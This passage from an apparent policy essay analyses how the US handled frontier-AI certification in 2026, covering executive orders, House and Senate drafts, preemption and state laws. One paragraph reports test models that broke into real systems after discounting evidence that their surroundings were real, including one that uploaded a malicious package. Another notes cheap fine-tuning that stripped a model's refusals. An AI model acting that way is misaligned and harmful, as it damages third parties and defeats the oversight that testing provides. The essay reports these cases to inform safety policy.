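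All these rules would bind companies, which have legal and reputational reasons to comply. They might reduce the risk of hidden flaws in American software or of dependence on Beijing, but a person planning a biological attack at home would ignore a list of approved models. The chairmen themselves cite a case from late September and early October in which, according to public reports, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. A rule about what banks may buy would not have stopped that attacker.

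The committees also want an American alternative good enough that businesses would choose it. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. This would help reduce dependence on China, but it would improve biosecurity only if the American models were safer after tampering. A government that pays for open models should therefore require filtered training data.

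### Models that only the developer uses

A company can use a new model for months before selling it. Its staff may have the model write code, run experiments or help to train its successor, often with fewer restrictions than customers would face. If the certificate is due only at release, nobody outside the company has to examine the model during that time.

Harm can begin during testing. CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* in September 2026 alongside coverage of a fourth hacking incident involving Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real systems. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The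 models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Because the harm came from a test, a decision about whether to sell the model would not have prevented it. A certifier would run similar tests and could cause a similar accident, which is a good reason to inspect the certifier's own security.

The most detailed proposal for internal models is Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It defines "deployment" to include a company's own use, so a developer would have to meet federal safety standards before any customer had access to the model. Government examiners would test models and inspect the company's practices at critical points in development. The group thinks the government has to do this work itself at first because there is no healthy market of private verifiers.

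The group pays special attention to automated AI research, which Anthropic's framework also covers, because it could move faster than standards and inspections and give people less and less chance to check the work. Developers would therefore file a confidential report every quarter, and another within four business days of any major change. Publicly traded American companies already report to investors on a similar schedule.

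The filings would rely on figures that an examiner could check, such as:

- the share of computing power that models use for research on their own;
- the share of the models' work that a person has reviewed;
- whether reviewers have enough time and information to judge that work, and can step in before the company uses it.

Suppose a company reports in March that people checked 40 per cent of the changes its models made to training code, and in June that they checked 4 per cent. The fall would be a good reason to send an examiner, though neither figure proves that anything is wrong. The plan forbids punishing a company for a truthful disclosure alone, which should encourage honest reporting. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, reported in October that the group's disclosure framework would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in building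 new models.

Voluntary access doesn't provide what a confidential filing would. Bot Mutiny reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that METR said the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic may have had good commercial reasons for the redactions, but a confidential filing would let an official read such evidence without a rival seeing it.

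In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's development or internal use. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of severe harm that was present or imminent. The word "imminent" causes the same problem for biological weapons as it does in Anthropic's draft bill, but the group's proposal handles slower dangers better. Each developer would have to write its own stopping conditions into its safety plan, and work would pause during any dispute over whether a safeguard was adequate.

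The disclosures would not show whether a model could help make a weapon. For a biology certificate, the simplest fix is to require testing earlier, when a company first gives a model to a large part of its staff. The company would have to run most of the tests before release anyway. It would object to the delay and would have to repeat some tests if training continued, but officials would learn about a dangerous model while the company still had the only copies.

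### Changes after certification

GLM-5.3 came out about two months after GLM-5.2. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Zhipu built both on the same base model. In July, CAISI had found GLM-5.2 far behind the best American models at building cyberattacks. It scored 21.4 per cent on a test where Mythos Preview scored 57.2. By late September, researchers at Anthropic thought GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind as Mythos Preview's. If a certifier had passed the base model in June because of its low cyber score, that assessment would have been badly out of date by autumn.

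A model's score also depends on the tools, instructions and thinking time it has. On AISI's simulated company network, models generally got further as they used more tokens, up to a limit of 100 million per attempt. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower without a particular set of instructions from Zhipu. If the company later lets its model think for ten times as long or operate laboratory software, the old score may be too low.

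Aviation regulators have dealt with modified products for decades. Under American rules, a change to an aircraft is minor if it has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, strength, reliability or anything else that affects its fitness to fly. For a major change, the maker must show that the altered aircraft still meets the requirements, and if the change is extensive enough, the aircraft needs a new certificate. A company that alters another company's design, for example by turning a passenger jet into a freighter, can apply for a supplemental certificate that covers only the alteration and its effects. A similar certificate would suit a start-up that retrains a certified AI model.

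The approach depends on knowing which changes are minor. Engineers can usually predict how a heavier engine will affect an aircraft's balance, but nobody can reliably predict how new training data will affect a model's knowledge of virology. The amount of computing power a change uses is a poor guide to how much it matters, since $4,400 of work removed nearly all of a model's refusals. The European Union's rule of thumb, which applies to modifications that use a third of the original computing power, would not cover that change.

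Even in aviation, a manufacturer's description of a change can mislead the regulator. Boeing presented the 737 MAX, with its dangerous new flight-control software, as a modification of a design that the FAA had first certified in 1967. An AI developer that decides which of its updates are minor could likewise understate the significance of an update, by mistake or on purpose.

The certifier could reduce the number of reviews by setting limits in advance, much as an aircraft's certificate sets a maximum weight. The developer would submit the model with every tool and the longest thinking time it planned to offer that year. Changes within those limits would need no new review, and other changes would need only the tests whose results they might affect. The table illustrates how this could work for biology.

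| Change | What the certifier repeats |
|---|---|
| A new price or screen layout | Nothing |
| Looser biology filters | The safeguard test |
| Laboratory software or a new search tool | The capability test, with the tool |
| More thinking time than the certificate allows | The capability test, at the new limit |
| Any further training | A quick version of both tests, and the full version if the scores move |

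The last row would be the most expensive because developers retrain their models often, though automated tests would keep the cost down. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says evaluation must "meaningfully persist" after release. The group's blueprint would also let an incident report or a whistleblower prompt a new examination, which would help catch changes the developer failed to declare. None of this works for an open-weight model, because strangers make the changes and have no reason to tell anyone.

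### Whether a leaky certificate is worth having

The best evidence that a temporary lead can be useful comes from Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public. Fasano and colleagues report that trusted defenders used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models. Those vulnerabilities still had to be fixed, and Anthropic is describing the success of its own policy. But AISI independently treats the gap between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

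The value of that time depends on the defence. Suppose defenders start work when a dangerous ability first appears in a closed model, and need *D* months. Open models gain the same ability after *L* months. If a certificate keeps the ability away from attackers until then, the unprotected period falls from *D* months to *D* − *L*, or to nothing if *L* is at least as long as *D*. With a lag of six months and invented figures for the defences:

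- repairing a set of software flaws takes 4 months, so there is no unprotected period;
- teaching DNA suppliers' software to recognise a new kind of dangerous sequence takes 12 months, so 6 remain;
- building a vaccine factory takes 36 months, so 30 remain.

A certificate for biology is therefore much less useful than one for cyberattacks unless the slow defences are already under way. The lead may also shrink. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for models released in most of 2025, and 4 to 7 months in 2026.

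The House chairmen believe that much of China's progress comes from harvesting the answers of American models. If so, withholding a dangerous ability from the public should also slow attempts to copy it. It evidently doesn't stop them, because Zhipu came close to Mythos Preview in one important skill even though Anthropic never released that model to the public.

Critics can reply that the leaks make the certificate worse than useless. It would burden American developers and push their customers to uncertified Chinese models, while attackers would have the same tools as before. This objection is strong against a broad licence that delays a whole model for months. It is much weaker against a short biology certificate, because the companies in the House investigation wanted models for customer support, programming and taking inventory. Airbnb's assistant would work just as well if it refused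 to discuss how viruses spread. The people most likely to switch are biologists whose legitimate questions get blocked, so the certificate should require safeguards that let verified researchers ask them.

The tests would also be useful to a government that had no control over foreign models. In July 2026 AISI declined to predict whether open models would match the sudden jumps that the best closed models had made in April. By late September one open model had come close. Biological tests on closed models would likewise give officials early notice of capabilities that anyone might be able to download a few months later. Officials could then tell DNA suppliers and public health laboratories what to prepare for.

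## Why the American attempts of 2026 produced no agreed minimum

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, giving American officials early notice of one dangerous capability. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems by itself. Over the next eight months, the White House, members of both parties in Congress and the leading companies proposed ways to check such models. Yet in early December, no federal rule required every frontier developer to put its models through a common test, let alone pass one.

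### From Mythos to the June order

The Trump administration spent its first year dismantling the AI safety measures it inherited, as Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) recounts. Mythos led officials to consider much stronger measures. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said they were studying an order under which future models would reach the public "after they've been proven safe". An early draft would have made government review compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Sources at the top companies told Axios that the companies were cooperating, partly to avoid harsher measures.

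By May the plan had shrunk to a voluntary review of up to 90 days, though some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). President Trump postponed the signing ceremony because he worried that the policy could weaken America's technological lead, Newsday reported. The version he signed on 2 June allowed up to 30 days. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change "the AI industry's latest victory".

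The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to set up the following arrangement.

1. Officials write classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building counts.
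3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The tests measure only cyber abilities, so a model that could coach a novice through growing a virus but was poor at hacking would not count as covered. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) concluded that the policy was about cybersecurity and national security rather than AI safety more broadly.

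The order also gives no role to CAISI, the government's own office for testing models, and a Commerce Department spokesperson declined to tell Axios' *AI+ Government* why. CAISI had meanwhile added agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its existing ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, so at that point the United States had two voluntary testing schemes and no compulsory one.

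The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), called the scheme "voluntary in form" but noted how much machinery it created. A later president or Congress could make the same tests compulsory without designing them from scratch. On the day the order was signed, the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, asked Congress to do so, according to California Insider's *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*.

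### Licensing in practice

The order includes a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar people who were not US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to the public on 26 June. Instead it launched a preview for a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the change "bad news" and said officials had asked for it. They cleared a broad launch by 8 July.

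In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that this was licensing. The government was deciding which standards a model had to meet, who could use it early and when the public could have it. OpenAI had agreed to its limits, but only two weeks after officials forced a competitor's models offline. Conner's think tank is progressive, but Londoño made a similar complaint from the libertarian Cato Institute, so the criticism does not depend on wanting more regulation or less.

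Conner also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the order. They probably didn't contradict it legally, because the disclaimer limits only its own section of the order and export controls rest on separate laws. Another clause prevents companies from enforcing the order in court. But Conner is right about the practical effect, because a company that read the disclaimer on 2 June could not have relied on it ten days later.

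The administration still describes its policy as voluntary cooperation and has publicly resisted anything like an FDA for AI. Officials privately admitted that a completely hands-off approach was untenable, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another president might have done the same. Anthropic and OpenAI both thought the government had gone further than the safety problems it had found justified.

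Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups wrote to the president that the framework "must be public". By then the government had a procedure for reviewing frontier models, but outsiders could not check whether the government treated companies alike.

### The House draft and the stalled order

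Two days after Trump signed the June order, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act. Trahan had complained that "no independent auditors verify their safety claims" (*Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*). The draft would have required licensed private verifiers to examine the largest developers twice a year, with fines of up to $1 million a day for violations. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*).

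Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). In July, the two sponsors, who had come closest to a deal, introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Trahan has since revised it, and by early December Obernolte had not formally joined her version.

The White House was also considering a private regulator modelled on FINRA, which regulates stockbrokers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop the plan, under which the regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The plan was meant to satisfy both Wall Street firms worried about cyberattacks and AI companies tired of improvised decisions. It resembled the proposal Demis Hassabis of Google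 DeepMind published the same week.

Officials circulated a draft order to create such a body, but it stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. It is unclear which objection stopped it, but in July officials had not settled what the body would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, was complaining that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. He had welcomed Hassabis's proposal as better than direct regulation, so he might have accepted a voluntary body but not one that could block a release.

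A president would also struggle to create the second kind by order. Congress gave FINRA's supervisor the legal authority that makes FINRA's rules binding, but it has passed no equivalent law for AI. Without such a law, the new body could have tested models only for companies that agreed to it, much as CAISI already does.

### The Senate's short list

Senate negotiators began with a shorter list of risks than most others in Washington. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, wrote that he was working on catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats. He was working with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, and John Thune, the Republican majority leader.

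The draft would have given developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, a legal obligation to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophes. The government could have blocked certain models it judged unsafe, and a company could have challenged the decision in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). The senators considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof of reasonable precautions, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026).

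On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the committee's lead Democrat, had made her concerns public. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Congress had still passed nothing by early December.

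Supporters of a short certificate hope that people who disagree about AI in general can agree about weapons. The Senate talks are evidence that such agreement is not enough. The negotiators agreed that a catastrophe was worth preventing, but they fought over who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. The negotiators also had not settled how much power the government would have.

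Cruz separately blocked a bill that would have required developers to give the government 45 days' access to their models. That is only 15 days longer than in the June order, so the bigger change was that developers could not have refused. Cruz evidently did not oppose every compulsory rule, because the draft he was negotiating would have let the government stop a release.

### The September accord and the task force

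On the day the Senate standstill became public, Trump gathered technology executives at the White House. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Microsoft, which Conner counts among the companies developing frontier models, did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

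Trump also signed an order that day replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order explains the name of the Super Intelligence Force, the task force he announced five days later. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its members include the vice president, the defence and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026).

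At its first official meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted a charter that gives it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three subjects, including biosecurity. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. But the task force warned companies against reporting incidents late, and one of its leaders is building a system to receive the reports. The tests in the June order left out biology, and the task force has so far promised only a report on it.

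The accord contained four commitments and no dates. Trump called it "morally binding", which means nobody can enforce it in court. The companies agreed to deadlines at a meeting with the task force in early December (Stan 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By 31 December each company will form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January it will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

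These deadlines are progress, but oddly, the deadline for hiring an auditor comes a month before the deadline for the standards that the auditor would check. Each company will also write its own standards, so a pass at one company may mean less than a pass at another. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish. The accord could still produce a common minimum if the six companies adopted the same standards, but they have not promised to.

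By then, Congress had three stronger proposals before it. The revised FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers, Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence, and the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. None had become law.

### Where the parties stood

Axios found in July that Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all wanted a small class of very powerful models to undergo outside testing before release, under a single American-led system. But they disagreed about what kind of institution was needed. Amodei wanted something like the FAA, and Hassabis something like FINRA. Altman wanted an international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies and reward compliance with access to models and markets.

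In the table below, the entry for safety researchers combines the views of researchers and advocacy groups. Open-model developers have no agreed position, so their entry describes how each question affects them.

| Party | Compulsory? | Who tests? | Who can block? | Which risks? | Override state laws? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | The developer, then an outside evaluator | An agency or a court | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated research | Only for a rigorous federal regime |
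| Google DeepMind | Not at first | A standards body funded mostly by industry | The body, once its tests are compulsory | Biology, cyber, deception | Wants one national system |
| OpenAI | Yes | CAISI | Nobody, under its federal blueprint | Includes biology and cyber | Wants one national system |
| White House | No | Government agencies for cyber; auditors hired by the companies | Officially nobody; in June, the Commerce Department | Cyber now; biosecurity under study | Yes |
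| House sponsors of the FRONTIER Act | Yes | Licensed private verifiers | The commerce secretary, if a catastrophe is imminent | Catastrophic risks | Some of them |
| Senate negotiators | Yes | In dispute | The government, subject to a federal court | Catastrophic risks, especially biological and nuclear | Yes |
| Open-model developers | A fixed cost is hardest on small ones | Anyone can test published weights | A block works only before publication | Misuse after someone removes the safeguards | One rule is simpler than fifty |
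| Safety researchers | Yes | Government or independent experts | Government | Catastrophic misuse and loss of control | No, or only for stronger federal protection |

Almost everyone in the table includes biological weapons, and most would make at least part of the system compulsory. They disagree much more about who tests, who can block a release and what happens to state laws.

Deciding who runs the tests may be easier than it looks. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than assessment by a new private industry. One well-funded office could handle five developers, so Congress could start with CAISI and license private verifiers later if the number of developers grew.

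### Preemption as the price of a deal

The White House and much of the industry wanted Congress to override state AI laws before they wanted federal tests. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and dropped it. That December Trump created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to limit some federal funding for states whose laws were "onerous". His legislative recommendations of March 2026 again asked Congress to override state laws.

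Preemption is therefore the most valuable thing that supporters of a federal test can offer AI companies. A company that already tests its models gains little from a law requiring it to, but a lot from not having to follow fifty sets of state rules. Safety advocates want a lot in return, because they would be giving up the laws that California, New York and Illinois have already passed. Each new state law makes companies more eager for a deal and leads safety advocates to ask for more.

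Trahan's office said the June draft would "federalise" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call noted that the bill did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. ARI had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's home state, urging her to oppose a ban on state AI laws.

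The scope of the ban was also uncertain. It covered state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws about use or deployment. It would have voided a state rule requiring developers to remove dangerous virology from their training data. But a rule requiring chatbots sold in the state to refuse dangerous virology questions might have survived, even though a developer would probably comply by training the model differently. Companies could have given up a lot for protection that courts might interpret narrowly.

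A time limit did not solve the problem either. The ban and CAISI's authority under the bill would both have ended after three years, so the two sides would have had to bargain again just as the new system was beginning to work.

If a certificate covered only biology, states might have to give up fewer of their own laws in exchange. Hopkins and colleagues suggested preempting only a narrow set of state laws, such as those on biosecurity. States would lose little, but companies would also gain little because they would still have to follow state laws on everything else.

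### Fear of a political veto

Many people who want the government to have the power to stop dangerous models do not trust the officials who would hold it. Conner imagines an administration that gives the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic one, early access to a new model before an election, and a president who delays one company's release while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. He does not say that either has happened, but he argues that under a secret framework nobody outside the government would find out.

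The administration's dispute with Anthropic made these fears more plausible. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with the company since February and was trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". When the Commerce Department restricted the same company's models in June, outsiders could not tell whether the aim was security or punishment. It may have been entirely security, but the government had published no criteria, so it had no good way to prove that.

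Conservatives have a similar fear about Trump's successors, who would inherit any power created under him. The James Madison Institute worries about officials who demand political changes to a model, a concern that applies to a president of either party.

Conner still wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with compulsory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. The Senate draft had one of these protections, a challenge in federal court. So fear of abuse does not rule out support for a veto, and people who distrust each other might accept one with enough limits.

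But each limit takes time, and delay matters most in an emergency. ARI has proposed a compromise that would let officials stop a release immediately, but the order would lapse within days unless a judge extended it. It would also help if officials told every developer what score counts as dangerous, while keeping the test questions secret. A company that failed could then compare its result with that score, and Congress could ask whether a rival with a similar score had received the same treatment.

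### Commercial rivalry

A frontier developer loses less from a delay if its competitors must wait too. In June, officials restricted models from Anthropic and OpenAI but not those of other companies. A rule for all developers would have spread the burden more fairly. Rivalry between American companies is therefore a reason for a common minimum, and it helps explain why their leaders began asking for one.

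Agreeing on the details is harder, because they affect which companies gain an advantage. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require. Start-ups and open-model developers mostly lack these. Meta, long the leading American publisher of open models, opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it thought the bill would discourage their release. NetChoice, a technology industry group, supported the June draft in general but objected to its "aggressive auditing regime", which it said could expose trade secrets.

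The June order gives officials a say in which trusted partners get early access to a powerful model. A bank or security company that gets one weeks before its competitors has a commercial advantage. Soon after Trump signed the order, Londoño warned that this provision could be abused.

Foreign competition makes a common American rule less attractive. In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled more expensive models from OpenAI and Anthropic and contributed to a fall in the shares of AI companies. Officials responded by speeding up their work on clearer rules for the industry, but Sacks took the model as evidence that America was already regulating too much.

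Developers' warnings about their own models are also hard to interpret. A researcher quoted by Axios said that frontier laboratories had good reasons for raising alarms but also "economic incentives to trumpet their capabilities". The researcher concluded that the government needs to be able to evaluate the models itself, which is sensible because legislators otherwise have to guess how much of a warning is advertising.

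### A minimum that becomes a ceiling

Brad Carson, the president of ARI, objected that the June draft would make today's state laws a federal ceiling instead of a floor. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed it, arguing that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Both groups want federal rules, so the draft lost some of its most likely supporters.

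There are two reasons to fear a weak federal minimum. Preemption would stop states from adding to it, and Congress might not return to the subject for years. AI changes so quickly that a test adequate in 2027 could be useless by 2029.

A federal minimum can let states require more. The federal minimum wage does, and many states have set a higher one. But a federal minimum can also become outdated. Congress left the wage at $7.25 for more than 15 years after 2009, though workers in states with higher rates had some protection from that neglect. A federal AI law that barred states from acting would offer no similar protection if Congress failed to update it.

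Such a floor would satisfy Carson, but it would take away what companies most hope to gain from a federal law. An expiry date on the preemption is a partial answer. A better one might be to preempt state laws only while the federal test is current, so that states could act again if the agency failed to update it on time. Companies would then have a reason to press for updates.

Advocates who reject every weak federal rule for fear that it will become a ceiling may end up with a voluntary accord that is weaker still. That is roughly what happened at the federal level in 2026, although the states kept their laws, which, unlike the accord, bind companies.

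### What the states managed to pass

CSIS compared six state bills with European rules and industry commitments. It found that modest bills close to existing industry practice became law, while the strongest failed. The most widely supported measures called for developers to assess severe risks, take steps to reduce them, and publish a safety plan. Most leading companies had already promised something similar.

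Legislators often dropped the stronger provisions. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, and none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes this. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required outside evaluation, but legislators removed that requirement after fierce opposition. California's legislators added a similar duty to SB 53 in July 2025 and later took it out.

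This evidence is useful, but it comes from only six bills. The best-known failure, SB 1047, resulted from a single veto by Governor Newsom, who objected to how the bill selected models as well as to its strictness. Illinois is an exception, since its legislators kept compulsory outside audits and its governor signed the bill.

Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have let in outside evaluators, and six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of December. A law requiring outside audits would therefore require less change from them in 2027 than it would have in 2025. If the pattern CSIS found continues, the voluntary accord could make a binding audit law easier to pass.

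Companies are less consistent in testing for biological risk. CSIS cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 finding that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to risks such as bioterrorism. A law requiring every frontier developer to run such tests and report the results would change a lot at all but the most careful companies. It would closely resemble the bills that have passed. Letting an official block a model because of its test results would go well beyond those bills, and supporters of that power have not yet agreed on who should hold it.
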